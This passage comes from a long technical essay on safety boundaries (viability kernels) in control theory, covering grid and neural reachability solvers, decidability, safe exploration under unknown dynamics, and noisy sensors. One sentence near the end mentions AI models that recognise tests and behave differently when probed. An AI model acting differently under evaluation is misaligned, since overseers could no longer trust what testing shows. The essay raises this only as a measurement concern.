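A filter must also allow for its reaction time. Suppose it checks the full-sized car ten times a second. At 20 m/s the car covers 2 m between checks, so the filter has to start braking below 27 m, although the boundary is at 25 m.

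Braking at the last possible moment is uncomfortable, and many engineers prefer a filter built on a *control barrier function*, which limits how fast the margin may shrink. A common rule is

dV/dt ≥ −αV

where α is a constant that the engineer chooses. With α at 1 per second, a driver at 20 m/s may coast as long as V is at least 20 m. The rule demands at least half braking when V is 10 m and full braking when V reaches zero.

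Either kind of filter inherits the errors in V. If the computed boundary is a metre too close to the wall, a filter that brakes exactly there will let the car hit the wall at 4 m/s.

### The cost of dimension

Computers usually solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation on a grid, storing a value of V at each point and updating every point at each backward step. With 100 points per dimension, each added dimension multiplies the memory needed by 100. A two-dimensional system like the car needs 10,000 points, and a six-dimensional one needs 10¹². At eight bytes per value, one copy of V takes 0.8 gigabytes in four dimensions, 80 gigabytes in five and 8 terabytes in six. A drone has twelve dimensions if the model includes its position, orientation, velocity and rotation.

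Kaynama and Oishi (2013), in *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel*, considered grid methods impractical beyond three or four dimensions. The classical method is still limited to low-dimensional systems because its computation grows exponentially with dimension, according to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026). Researchers have found several ways to handle more dimensions, but each gives up part of the guarantee.

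*Decomposition* replaces one large problem with several small ones. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* uses the example of a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Its state consists of two position coordinates and a heading. The heading affects both coordinates, but the coordinates do not affect each other, so each coordinate can be paired with the heading in a separate calculation. At 100 points per dimension, two grids of 10,000 points then replace one of a million. The paper also applies the technique to a six-dimensional model of an acrobatic drone and a ten-dimensional model of a drone near hover. A full grid for the ten-dimensional model would need 10²⁰ points.

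Splitting a system can go badly wrong if the parts share a control. Kaynama and Oishi give an example with two quantities, both of which must stay between −1 and 1, and one control u, also between −1 and 1:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = x₂ − u

Each quantity, taken separately, can be kept in range from any starting point, so the split calculation labels the entire square safe. At (1, 1), however, keeping the first in range requires u = −1 and keeping the second in range requires u = +1, so the system leaves the square whatever the controller does. Adding the two equations cancels the control and shows that x₁ + x₂ grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly zero. With no time limit, the true kernel is therefore only the part of the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0 inside the square.

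The split is exact if each part has its own controls and its own constraints. If the parts share a control, the split is still exact for failure at a fixed time, provided that failure requires both parts to violate their constraints at once, as when a vehicle overlaps an obstacle in both coordinates. Tubes need further conditions, because overlapping in one coordinate now and the other later is not a collision. Disturbances make the results slightly too cautious.

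*Polynomial certificates* need no grid. A *barrier certificate* is a function that is positive inside a set and zero on its edge, and it proves the set viable because at every point on the edge some control keeps the function from decreasing. If the dynamics and constraints are polynomials, a computer can search for a polynomial certificate by the *sum-of-squares* method. A sum of squared polynomials is never negative, so rewriting an expression in that form proves that it is nonnegative at every state. A polynomial of degree four in six variables has only 210 coefficients, compared with the grid's 10¹² points. For the braking car, d − v²/(2a) is a certificate.

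A certificate proves that the states inside its set are safe, but states outside it may be safe too. Kaynama and Oishi also warn that a search may find no certificate no matter how simple the dynamics are, so a failed search is not evidence of danger.

Neural solvers can attempt higher dimensions than either. *DeepReach* (2020) trains a neural network to approximate V by penalising violations of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states. *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes* (2024) builds the condition V(x, T) = l(x) into the form of the network, so it holds regardless of training, and *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) proposes another variant. But a network can satisfy the equation closely at most states and still have the wrong sign at some of them. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) point out in *A Quantitative Approach to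 Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* that these approximations generally come with no guarantee of correctness.

Testing can restore a weaker guarantee, and *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes* recovers sets that are safe with a stated probability. If 3,000 states drawn at random from a supposedly safe set all stay safe in simulation, one can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the set is unsafe. But the 0.1% limit applies to the set as a whole. The unsafe states are likely to lie near the boundary, and a filter that intervenes only at the last moment lets the system go there.

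### Bracketing the truth

Rounding to a grid can make a program label unsafe states safe, even in one dimension. Suppose a boat drifts 0.4 m per step towards a waterfall and nobody aboard can stop it, so the true kernel is empty. A program stores the boat's distance from the waterfall in whole metres, rounding each new distance to the nearest one. From 1 m the boat drifts to 0.6 m, which the program rounds back to 1 m. On the grid the boat never moves, so the program keeps that position in the kernel.

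A half-metre grid fixes this mistake. But if the programmer also halves the time step, the boat drifts only 0.2 m per step, which rounds to zero again.

Practical solvers usually make smaller errors, but Tabbara and colleagues note that standard Hamilton-Jacobi solvers do not guarantee, at any given resolution, that the computed set lies inside or outside the true one. Grid-based viability algorithms also lack this guarantee and may classify unsafe states as safe. Both methods become exact only as the grid spacing shrinks to zero.

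A more reliable approach is to compute two sets, an *inner approximation* that lies entirely within the true kernel and an *outer approximation* that contains all of it. For the car on the grid, the zero-speed states form an inner approximation, since a stopped car can stay stopped, and the states left after the first pass form an outer one. States in the inner set are certainly safe, states outside the outer set are certainly doomed, and the rest are undecided.

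A safety filter should use an inner approximation of the viability kernel. Leaving that approximation doesn't prove that it is too late, because the system may still be safe, so a claim that it is too late requires an outer approximation.

The method of Tabbara and colleagues produces both. It computes a capture basin, which the paper calls the *reach-avoid set*. The program divides the state space into cells. For each cell and each action, it calculates a box guaranteed to contain every state the system could move to from that cell. The box generally overlaps several other cells. The program then computes a lower bound on V by assuming the system always lands in the worst of them, and an upper bound by assuming it always lands in the best. If the lower bound is positive, the system can reach the target safely from every state in the cell. If the upper bound is zero or less, it can't do so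 from any of them. The program splits each unclassified cell in two and repeats the calculation.

The same reasoning applies to the drifting boat. A boat in the cell from 0.5 m to 1.5 m drifts to between 0.1 m and 1.1 m, a range that overlaps both its original cell and the next one. At worst the boat goes over the waterfall, and at best it stays in its cell, so the program leaves the cell unclassified instead of calling it safe. Once the cells are narrower than 0.4 m, the boat must leave its cell at every step, and the program can certify that the boat is lost.

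Tabbara and colleagues ran the method on a laptop with 18 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how much of each state space the method classified as safe or lost.

| System | Dimensions | Volume classified | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 97.7% | 292 seconds |
| Aircraft evading a pursuer | 3 | 88.0% | 1,301 seconds |
| Point mass accelerating in a plane | 4 | 94.3% | 1,910 seconds |
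| Kinematic bicycle, a simple car model | 5 | 11.5% | ran out of memory |

The bicycle figure comes from the eighth round of splitting; the ninth exceeded the available memory. The method gives sound answers, but as with any other grid method, the memory and computation it needs grow steeply with the number of dimensions.

The fifth test system was the steering-only car, which has three dimensions. Tabbara and colleagues simulated one random state from each of the 983,988 cells that the program had certified as safe, and every one reached the target within the predicted time. With no splitting, the program took under three seconds. A standard Hamilton-Jacobi solver at the same resolution took 8,046 seconds, but it was solving a continuous-time version, so the comparison is not quite fair.

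These guarantees apply to the model as written, which advances time in steps of 0.3 seconds for most of the systems, so a trajectory that clips an obstacle between two steps does not count as a failure. The experiments also allow only a short list of actions, as few as three turning rates for the steering-only car. A driver who could turn at intermediate rates might escape a state that the program certifies as lost.

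### Questions that no algorithm can settle

More memory and better methods can shrink the undecided region. For some classes of system, though, mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a starting state is safe.

The *reachability problem* asks whether a system that starts in one given place ever reaches another. Ravi and Shyamasundar, in *Approximate Computation of Reach Sets in Hybrid Systems*, define a *decision procedure* for it as an algorithm that always stops with the correct answer, yes or no. A *semi-decision procedure* is never wrong and always stops if the answer is yes, but it may run forever if the answer is no. Step-by-step simulation of a system without controls is a semi-decision procedure for failure. If failure is coming, the simulation will eventually reach it, but a million safe steps do not prove that the next one will be safe. A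 problem is *undecidable* for a class of systems if no single decision procedure works for every member of the class.

If a system has no controls, each state has only one future, and the state belongs to the viability kernel exactly when that future never enters the failure set. Whenever it is undecidable whether the future enters the failure set, membership in the kernel is undecidable too.

*Piecewise-constant-derivative systems* divide space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. A point moves through each region at a constant velocity and changes direction only at the borders. The classic result, as *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) recounts, is Eugene Asarin, Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli's proof that reachability in these systems is decidable in two dimensions and undecidable in three or more. The systems are completely deterministic,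 as *Weak Singular Hybrid Automata* (2013) notes, so reachability can be undecidable even when there is no control to choose.

Calculation can fail because a moving point can behave like a computer. The digits of a coordinate can store memory, and a designer can arrange the regions so that each time the point completes a circuit, its motion shifts and rewrites those digits according to a program. Predicting whether the point ever reaches a certain region then amounts to predicting whether the program ever halts, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do in general. The construction needs at least three dimensions, because a path in two dimensions cannot cross itself without repeating, which leaves the point too little room.

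Reachability does not always become undecidable at three dimensions. For systems that jump from point to point by a piecewise-linear rule instead of moving continuously, it is already undecidable in two dimensions, as Fremont (2013) notes in *The Reachability Problem for Affine Functions on the Integers*. The one-dimensional case was still open when Kurganskyy and Potapov (2015) studied it in *Reachability problems for PAMs*, even for rules that split the line into only two intervals and, in each, multiply by one constant and add another. Tveretina and Funke (2011) proved in *Deciding Reachability for 3-Dimensional Multi-Linear Systems* that reachability is decidable for three-dimensional piecewise-constant-derivative systems that meet certain extra conditions.

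Reachability is not known to be decidable in general even for linear systems with bounded controls, which are among the simplest in control theory. Dantam and Pouly (2021), in *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, proved decidability for several special cases, some only by assuming an unproved conjecture in number theory, and described the general problem as open. They also observed that the boundary of the reachable set is the "only" difficult part, because for any point off the boundary, increasingly tight inner and outer approximations eventually show whether the point is reachable.

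### The reply from robustness

The point that behaves like a computer needs infinite precision, because its millionth digit matters as much as its first. No physical quantity is that exact. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (Blanc and Bournez, 2023) describes a folklore conjecture among people who verify systems that undecidability comes from this kind of sensitivity and never occurs in "real" systems.

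A theorem supports the folklore. A system is *robust* if any target it cannot reach on its own also stays out of reach when disturbances shift the system by up to ε at every step, provided that ε is small enough. Earlier researchers proved that reachability is decidable for several kinds of robust systems, including piecewise-constant-derivative ones, and Blanc and Bournez extend the result to much more general systems.

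The proof idea is to run two searches side by side. One simulates the system and stops if it reaches the target. The other takes smaller and smaller values of ε, divides the space into cells fine enough for each ε, and checks whether any chain of cells leads to the target. Each check ends because the number of cells is finite. If no chain exists for some ε, the target is out of reach and the search stops. In a robust system one of the two searches must eventually stop, so together they form a decision procedure. If the system is not robust, both may run forever, and there is no way to tell while they are running whether either will stop.

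A decidable problem can still take far too long to solve. Blanc and Bournez show that if only a modest number of digits matter, the memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the running time may still grow exponentially. They get polynomial running time from a different assumption, which in effect limits the length of the relevant trajectories.

The undecidability theorems apply to classes of systems, and a particular system in an undecidable class may still be easy to solve. For example, a three-dimensional space in which every region pushes the point in the same direction belongs to such a class, yet anyone can see where the point will go. The theorem rules out only a single algorithm that handles every arrangement of regions. The boundary still exists, since each state is either in the kernel or not. To show that the boundary of a real system cannot be calculated,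 someone would have to show that the system can carry out arbitrary computations and that its safety depends on the results.

The robustness theorem has a similar limit, because it does not establish that any particular system is robust. Engineers have to argue for that from the system's dynamics, so they need to know those dynamics.

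## When the dynamics are not known

The braking car's boundary lies 25 m from the wall at 20 m/s because its brakes can slow it at 8 m/s². Suppose the driver has never used these brakes and knows only that their maximum deceleration is between 4 and 8 m/s². The stopping distance, v²/(2a), is then between 25 m and 50 m, so the driver can place the boundary only within a band. The car is certainly viable at 50 m or more and certainly not viable at less than 25 m, but in between the driver cannot tell.

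The car still has an exact boundary, since its brakes have some definite strength. A driver who assumes 8 m/s² and brakes 40 m from the wall expects to stop with 15 m to spare. If the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the car hits the wall at about 9 m/s. The driver feels the weak brakes almost at once and can work out that the last chance to stop was at 50 m, half a second before braking began.

People may identify a point of no return only in hindsight. The boundary depends on how strong the controls are, which people can learn only by using them, and they tend to put off using an unpleasant control until they think they need it.

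The epidemic described earlier has the same problem on a longer timescale. With 1% of the population infected, the hospitals will cope if the strictest measures cut transmission to 1.2 infections per case, but not if they cut it only to 1.5. Officials who have never imposed those measures don't know which figure is right. A week after the measures begin, infections will have risen by roughly 15% if it is 1.2 and 40% if it is 1.5, in which case the officials also learn that they were too late almost from the start.

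### Planning for every model, or for most of them

One response to an unknown parameter is to plan for the worst value it could have. A *robust kernel* contains the states from which a single policy keeps the system safe under every model in a stated family:

Rob(K) = { x₀ : ∃ policy, ∀ models in the family, ∀ t ≥ 0, x(t) ∈ K }

For the hire car, this puts the boundary at 50 m. The other common response is to accept some risk. A *probabilistic kernel* contains the states from which some policy keeps the system safe with at least a stated probability p:

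Prob(K, p) = { x₀ : ∃ policy, P(x(t) ∈ K for all t ≥ 0) ≥ p }

This needs a probability distribution over the models as well as a list of them. If the driver considers every deceleration between 4 and 8 m/s² equally likely, the boundary at 20 m/s depends on p as follows.

| Required probability of stopping | Boundary |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50 m |
| 95% | 47.6 m |
| 75% | 40 m |
| 50% | 33.3 m |

The driver who braked at 40 m was taking a 25% risk. That figure reflects the driver's incomplete knowledge of the car, which either always stops from 40 m or never does. Repeated attempts with the same car would therefore all have the same result.

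Both definitions fix the policy before the model, so the policy must be chosen without knowing which model is true. For the car this makes no difference, because full braking is best whatever the brakes are like. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives an example where it does. An explorer can enter a place with two possible routes home, each equally likely to be the real one. A safe route exists under either model, but if a wrong choice is final, an explorer who enters has a 50% chance of getting home.

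Moldovan and Abbeel also show that sorting states into safe and unsafe is not enough once some risk is acceptable, because the same state can be part of a safe plan and of an unsafe one. The probability of staying safe therefore depends on the whole plan. For example, a rover with a 1% chance of slipping each time it crosses a ridge has a 99% chance of surviving one crossing and a 37% chance of surviving a hundred.

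Neither kernel offers any protection if the true system lies outside the family. If the hire car's brakes can slow it at only 3 m/s², it needs 67 m to stop. A driver who brakes at 50 m, where the table gives a 100% chance of stopping, hits the wall at 10 m/s.

Widening the family helps, but it quickly shrinks the set of states that count as safe. Allowing for brakes as weak as 1 m/s² moves the robust boundary out to 200 m, and allowing for brakes that do not work at all means a moving car is not safe at any distance.

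### Checking the model in flight

A compromise is to start with a cautious family, narrow it as data come in, and keep checking that the real system still belongs to it. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, tried this on small quadrotors learning to fly up and down in a room. They modeled the vehicle's vertical acceleration as the sum of a part predicted from its thrust and an unknown part that could vary with height and speed.

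Fisac and colleagues estimated the unknown part with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that treats an unknown function as random but fairly smooth. It predicts the function's value at every state, with an error bar that is narrow near past measurements and wider elsewhere. They used the 95% interval at each state to define their family, then computed the robust kernel by assuming that the extra acceleration would always take the worst value allowed. A safety filter took over from the learning program at the edge of that kernel.

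The 95% applies to each state separately. If the errors at 100 states were independent, the probability that all 100 intervals are right would be only 0.6%. Errors at neighbouring states are usually correlated, so the true probability is higher, but still below 95%.

Fisac and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds even if some intervals are wrong, provided the intervals are right along one contour of the value function between the vehicle and the boundary. The vehicle would have to cross that contour to get out. Available numerical methods could check only about 25 points on a contour at once, so in flight the researchers used a weaker test, checking whether the latest measurements still fitted the interval at the vehicle's present state. If the fit was too poor, the filter took over early.

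The experiments had a floor at 0 m and a ceiling at 2.8 m. In one flight the learning program began with all its settings at zero, so it first let the quadrotor drop. The filter, which allowed for an error of 1.5 m/s² either way, applied full thrust and stopped the fall. After about 40 seconds the program had learned to climb. By 60 seconds it was roughly following a target path that dipped to 10 cm above the floor, and the vehicle never crashed.

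In another flight, the computer replaced that cautious bound with one learned from only 10 seconds of data, and the resulting safe set was too large. The measurements kept approaching the edge of the new intervals, so the filter held the vehicle away from the floor until 20 seconds of data gave a better estimate.

In the last experiment, a fan on the floor blew at the quadrotor and took its dynamics outside the assumed family, which allowed for disturbances of up to 2 m/s² in either direction. That bound had been ample until then. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the in-flight check, but when the check was on, the filter detected the mismatch and kept the vehicle out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

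The fan pointed slightly upward, so its effect grew as the quadrotor descended, and the check could presumably detect the disturbance early. It could not have done so if the disturbance had been confined to the last few centimetres of the descent.

### Learning from failures

Other methods learn by trial and error, without a model of the dynamics. In *A Learnable Safety Measure*, Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) score each state by how many of the available actions would keep the system viable. For the earlier driver with 8 m/s² brakes, who could change the pedal only once a second, every pedal setting does so at 45 m, but only half do at 34 m. The measure shrinks to zero at the boundary, so a program can detect that the system is approaching it.

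Extrapolation is not exact, however. A straight line through the values at 45 m and 34 m reaches zero at 23 m, 2 m too close to the wall.

The program must also learn the measure itself, and a trial gives it a certain value only if the trial ends in failure. If the system survives a step, the next state may be viable or doomed, so the program must use its current estimate for that state. Correct values spread backwards from the failures, first to states one step from failing, then to those two steps away, and so on. Heim and colleagues prove that, with unlimited random trials over a finite set of states and actions, the estimates for all doomed states converge to zero.

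Their practical version uses a Gaussian process to learn from far fewer trials. Among the actions that it considers safe enough, the program picks the one it is least sure about. Heim and colleagues tested it in two simulations:

- A hovering spaceship had to avoid crashing under gravity that grew stronger near the ground. They deliberately gave the program a bad initial guess. After 250 trials it had nearly found the true boundary, with a failure rate of 8%, or about 20 crashes.
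- A simple model of a running robot had to avoid falling over or reversing direction. After 500 trials the program had found most of the safe set, again with an 8% failure rate, or about 40 failures.

For the running robot, the program found the smooth parts of the boundary with few or no failures. One edge was abrupt, and the measure did not shrink near it to give warning, so the program had to fail many times to find it. Each failure required only a reset. Heim and colleagues recommend the method for systems whose failures are "costly but not critical", since it does not guarantee that failures will be avoided during learning.

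Many designers of learning programs subtract a large penalty from the reward when the system fails. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) show when this is enough to keep the system safe. They consider deterministic systems in which every unviable state leads to failure within a maximum time T, and prove that some finite penalty makes every optimal policy stay in the viability kernel if it starts there. Such a policy also earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory, and the unviable states then stand out by their low expected reward.

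The longer a system can keep going after failure has become unavoidable, the larger the penalty must be, because the program discounts the future and so gives a later failure less weight. In one of their examples, a robot loses a point per second on a shelf, except at the far end, and gains a point per second while falling off it, so the reward encourages jumping. A point one second away is worth 37% of a point now. With the shelf length and speed they use, their formula gives a minimum penalty of 4.4 points if the fall takes one second, 295 if it takes five and about 44,000 if it takes ten.

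Designers also can't use a penalty to tell a program that a small risk is acceptable. Suppose one action is safe and earns nothing, while another earns a point and then leads to failure. The best policy always takes the second action if the penalty is below a critical value, and never takes it if the penalty is above that value. At the critical value, every mixture of the two actions scores the same, so the score doesn't favor policies that take the second action only as often as the designers would allow.

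These results describe the best policy, but a program must still find it. In a second example, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. Massiani and colleagues needed penalties of 111 and 136 for two reward schemes. They computed both from a known model, so the satellite never had to fail, whereas a program without a model would learn about the penalty by incurring it.

### Learning without failures

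Someone who can measure how close failure is may not need to fail to find the limit. Suppose a wader who can safely stand in 1.5 m of water is exploring a murky lake with a measuring stick, and knows that the bottom never drops by more than 10 cm per metre. Where the water is 1 m deep, the next 5 m are safe. If the bottom actually drops by 5 cm per metre, the water is 1.25 m deep after those 5 m, and another 2.5 m are safe. Each advance at this slope halves the remaining distance to the 1.5 m line, so the wader can get as close to it as the stick's accuracy allows without stepping over it.

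Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, turn this reasoning into an algorithm called SafeMDP. (A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent chooses an action in each state and moves to another state, possibly by chance.) An unvisited state s counts as safe if some state s′ already in the safe set satisfies

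l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h

Here l(s′) is a lower confidence bound on the measured safety quantity at s′, L is the maximum rate at which the quantity can change with distance, and h is the minimum acceptable value. The agent enters s only if it can also get there and back safely. Requiring a safe return keeps it out of states that are safe themselves but from which failure is unavoidable.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability as high as the designer chooses, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state and still finds the whole safely reachable region to within a specified accuracy. The proof assumes that the safety quantity varies continuously and that exploration starts from a safe place, without which they call the goal "hopeless".

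The test of the algorithm used a simulated rover and real height data for a 120 m by 70 m patch of Mars. The rover did not know the heights in advance and had to avoid climbing slopes that were too steep. Each program ran for 525 measurements or until it first attempted something unsafe.

| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area, with no unsafe action |
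| No requirement of a way back | Soon got stuck |
| No safety limit on slopes | Entered the edge of a crater and attempted an unsafe action |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |
| Safe, but not seeking to enlarge the safe area | No unsafe action, but explored only a small part |

This is good evidence that exploration without failures is possible. But the theorem does not cover the run, because Turchetta and colleagues tuned the smoothness settings to get both safety and useful exploration, and used narrower error bars than the proof requires. The rover knew exactly where each move would take it and had to learn which places were acceptable, whereas the hire-car driver has to learn how the car responds.

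Moldovan and Abbeel deal with uncertainty about where the agent's moves lead. They count an exploration plan as safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, a return policy can bring it home with probability at least δ, averaged over all the models the agent considers possible. Deciding whether any such plan exists is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They therefore impose a stricter condition that is easier to check. In one small test, that condition overestimated the risk of getting trapped by a factor of two.

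Averaging the possible models into one simplifies planning but can hide a trap. For example, a door may be equally likely to be locked or unlocked. In the averaged model, every push has a 50% chance of opening it, so someone who keeps pushing will eventually get out. In reality, there is a 50% chance that the door is locked and no amount of pushing will open it.

Their main experiment also used Martian terrain, an area of 2 km by 1 km divided into 20 m squares. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so many craters were traps. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed in 15,000 steps, measured as a reduction in entropy.

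| Required chance of getting home | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it promptly got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with the averaged model did just as badly, even with a required 98% chance of safety. A requirement of 100% was impossible to meet. Among the rovers with a workable requirement, those allowed more risk learned more.

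### Does someone have to cross the boundary to find it?

The hire-car driver found the boundary by crossing it, but experiments with physical or simulated vehicles show that there are other ways to find it.

| Experiment | What it relied on | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues, quadrotors with the in-flight check | A cautious starting bound and live measurements | None |
| Same, fan experiment without the check | A cautious starting bound | Repeated collisions with the ground |
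| Turchetta and colleagues, Mars rover | A safe start, known moves and smooth terrain | None |
| Heim and colleagues, spaceship | A simulator and resets | About 20 in 250 trials |
| Same, running robot | A simulator and resets | About 40 in 500 trials |

The claim is therefore false as a general rule. Even the hire-car driver could have avoided the crash by testing the brakes at 100 m. Half a second of full braking would have slowed the car by 2 m/s with the weak brakes or 4 m/s with the strong ones, and either way the driver would still have had plenty of room to stop.

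That test depends on two assumptions, that the driver starts far enough from the wall to be safe whatever the result, and that the brakes work as well near the wall as they do at 100 m. If the last 60 m of road are icy, the test gives the wrong answer. The quadrotor and the rover depended on similar assumptions about a *safe starting set* and *smoothness*. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how people learning to fly a model helicopter also start from a safe state, hovering so low at first that they can switch it off and land.

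Simulators and repeatable trials help in another way, by letting someone cross the boundary with little harm. A hire company could crash one car on a test track and apply the result to the rest of the fleet, but only if the other cars have the same brakes. Similarly, a simulator reveals the boundary of the simulated system, which may differ from that of the real one.

A process that happens only once lacks most of these advantages. Nobody can repeat it, and building a simulator requires knowing the dynamics, which are in doubt. The dynamics may well be smooth, but past observations cannot rule out a jump in them at states the process has never visited.

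A safe starting set is also harder to establish than it looks. A process that has not failed yet may already be unviable, as the epidemic was at its first case. Turchetta and colleagues could give their rover a starting set they knew to be safe. For an unfamiliar process with a long delay between crossing the boundary and failing, a history without failure is weak evidence that the present state is in such a set.

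People can still narrow the band by testing the controls while the margin is large under every plausible model, as the driver could have done at 100 m, and by borrowing data from similar cases. A city that an epidemic reaches late can learn from the first city how well the measures work, although the first city had to find out for itself. Testing the controls also requires someone to measure the effect, and a driver who taps the brakes with a broken speedometer may learn little about how far away the boundary is.

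## When the state cannot be fully observed

A driver approaching a wall can know exactly how strong the brakes are and still miss the last chance to stop, because the instruments that measure speed and distance can be wrong. Suppose the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s², the speedometer can be off by up to 2 m/s, and the distance sensor can be off by up to 3 m. When the speedometer shows 20 m/s, the car may be going 22 m/s, which requires 22²/16 = 30.25 m to stop, and it may be 3 m closer to the wall than the sensor shows. The driver can therefore be sure of stopping only if the sensor shows at least 33.25 m, compared with 25 m if both instruments were perfect.

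The errors may also be in the driver's favour. If the car's true speed is 18 m/s, it needs only 20.25 m to stop, and the wall may be 3 m further away than displayed. So a crash is certain only if the display shows less than 17.25 m.

| Displayed distance at a displayed 20 m/s | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 33.25 m or more | Certainly viable |
| From 17.25 m up to 33.25 m | Undetermined |
| Less than 17.25 m | Certainly unviable |

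The inner and outer approximations of the kernel discussed earlier led to the same three verdicts, but a finer grid could shrink the undecided region. In this case the boundary is already exact, so only better information about the car would reduce the uncertainty.

A delay also moves the displayed boundary. If perfect sensors show the state as it was one second ago, a car coasting at 20 m/s is 20 m closer to the wall than the display shows, so the driver must brake when it shows 45 m. The true boundary is still at 25 m, and a driver who knows about the delay and has not touched the pedals can work out the present state exactly. The delay and the errors together move the displayed boundary to 55.25 m. This is 2 m more than adding the two corrections separately would give, because a car doing 22 m/s travels 2 m further during the delay than one doing 20 m/s.

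Delays matter more when the state grows quickly. If infections double every week and the figures are two weeks old, a reported 0.25% means about 1% today, a level at which it was already too late in the earlier epidemic example.

### One policy for every possible state

The *information set* I contains every state consistent with the observations so far and the controls already applied. A controller in this position can guarantee safety if

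∃ policy based on observations, ∀ x₀ ∈ I, ∀ t ≥ 0, x(t) ∈ K

This is stricter than requiring each state in I to be viable on its own:

∀ x₀ ∈ I, ∃ control, ∀ t ≥ 0, x(t) ∈ K

The weaker condition lets the control depend on the true state, which the controller cannot see. The stricter condition has the same form as the robust kernel that *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) defines for uncertain parameters.

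For the braking car the two conditions agree, because full braking is the safest response in every state. They differ when two possible states need opposite actions. Suppose a car is doing 20 m/s in fog towards a parked van. The driver knows how far away the van is, but not whether it is on the left or the right of the road. To get past, the car must shift 2 m to the other side, which takes 0.71 seconds and 14 m of road, as in the earlier swerving example.

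At 20 m from the van, the driver can no longer stop. The driver can still avoid a van on the left by steering right, or one on the right by steering left, so both states are viable. But the two states look the same in the fog, so the driver has to do the same thing in both. Steering to either side hits the van if it is on that side, and going straight hits it in both cases.

The policy can make use of later observations, so it matters when the van will come into view. If the driver can tell which side it is on from 10 m away, the car must be slow enough by then to complete the swerve in 10 m, which means at most 14.1 m/s. Braking down to that speed takes 12.5 m, so the driver must start at least 22.5 m from the van. (This assumes that the car cannot brake and swerve at once.)

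| When the driver learns which side the van is on | Boundary at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| From far away | 14 m |
| At 10 m | 22.5 m |
| Never | 25 m |

Many controllers replace the information set with a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states. If the van is equally likely to be on either side, a driver who guesses at 20 m has a 50% chance of missing it. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a safety filter that acts on such a belief and aims to limit the probability of failure over a whole mission. Earlier filters of this kind limited that probability only at each moment, so the risks could add up, as they did for the rover on the ridge.

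### Dating the crossing afterwards

A controller can update its information set in two steps. It first computes where each possible state would have moved under the controls applied, then discards the predicted states that conflict with the latest reading. Estimating the present state from past and present data is called *filtering*, which is unrelated to safety filters. *Smoothing* means re-estimating an earlier state using data that arrived later.

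Suppose the driver with inaccurate instruments brakes fully when the display shows 30 m and 20 m/s. Whether the car can still stop is undetermined at that moment, however carefully the driver reads the display. The car then hits the wall 1.85 seconds later at 7.2 m/s. From those two figures, an investigator can work out the true speed and distance, which the driver could not know. Braking at 8 m/s² for 1.85 seconds removes 14.8 m/s, so the car was doing 22 m/s when the brakes came on, and it was 27 m from the wall. It needed 30.25 m to stop, so the last chance to stop had passed 3.25 m earlier, about 0.15 seconds before the driver braked.

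Early readings may be consistent with both sides of the boundary, so people can often tell when a system crossed it only after observing the consequences. Identifying the crossing late therefore doesn't prove that anyone was careless. Later data help only if the possible states eventually produce different observations.

### The cost of a closer look

The driver in the fog gets better information by moving towards the van. This is safe from 22.5 m or more if the driver brakes on the way, but from any closer the van comes into view too late for the driver to avoid it.

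Measurements that take time also require a larger safety margin. Suppose the driver with inaccurate instruments can get an exact reading by coasting for half a second. The car may cover 11 m in that time, so the driver can be certain of still having room to stop only if the display shows at least 44.25 m before the measurement starts. Between 33.25 m and 44.25 m, braking at once is certainly safe, but waiting for the reading may not be. Below 33.25 m, the driver has no safety reason to wait, because full braking is best whatever the reading is. Information about the van is more useful because it determines which way to steer.

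Probing cannot reveal some hidden differences between states. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) notes that in a linear system, where the rates of change are weighted sums of the state variables and controls, if one input can distinguish two states, every input can. Probing such a system therefore reveals nothing that ordinary operation would not. In other systems, two states may look identical only because the controller never applies the input that would distinguish them. A probe can also mislead if the system behaves differently when probed, which is a concern with AI models that recognise tests.

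### Computing the boundary from camera images

The driver at least knows which quantities are uncertain. When a robot lifts an open bag of sweets, nobody can practically write down the position of every sweet and the shape of the bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a safety filter that works from camera images instead.

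The filter relies on a *world model*, a neural network trained on recordings of the robot. One part, the *encoder*, compresses the images into a *latent state*, a long list of numbers that stands in for the true state. Another part predicts the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action. A separate classifier, trained on images labelled as safe or failed, supplies the margin l. A learning program then estimates the value function V by trial and error inside the world model, where failures do no damage. The filter takes over if V at the predicted next latent state is at or below a small positive threshold.

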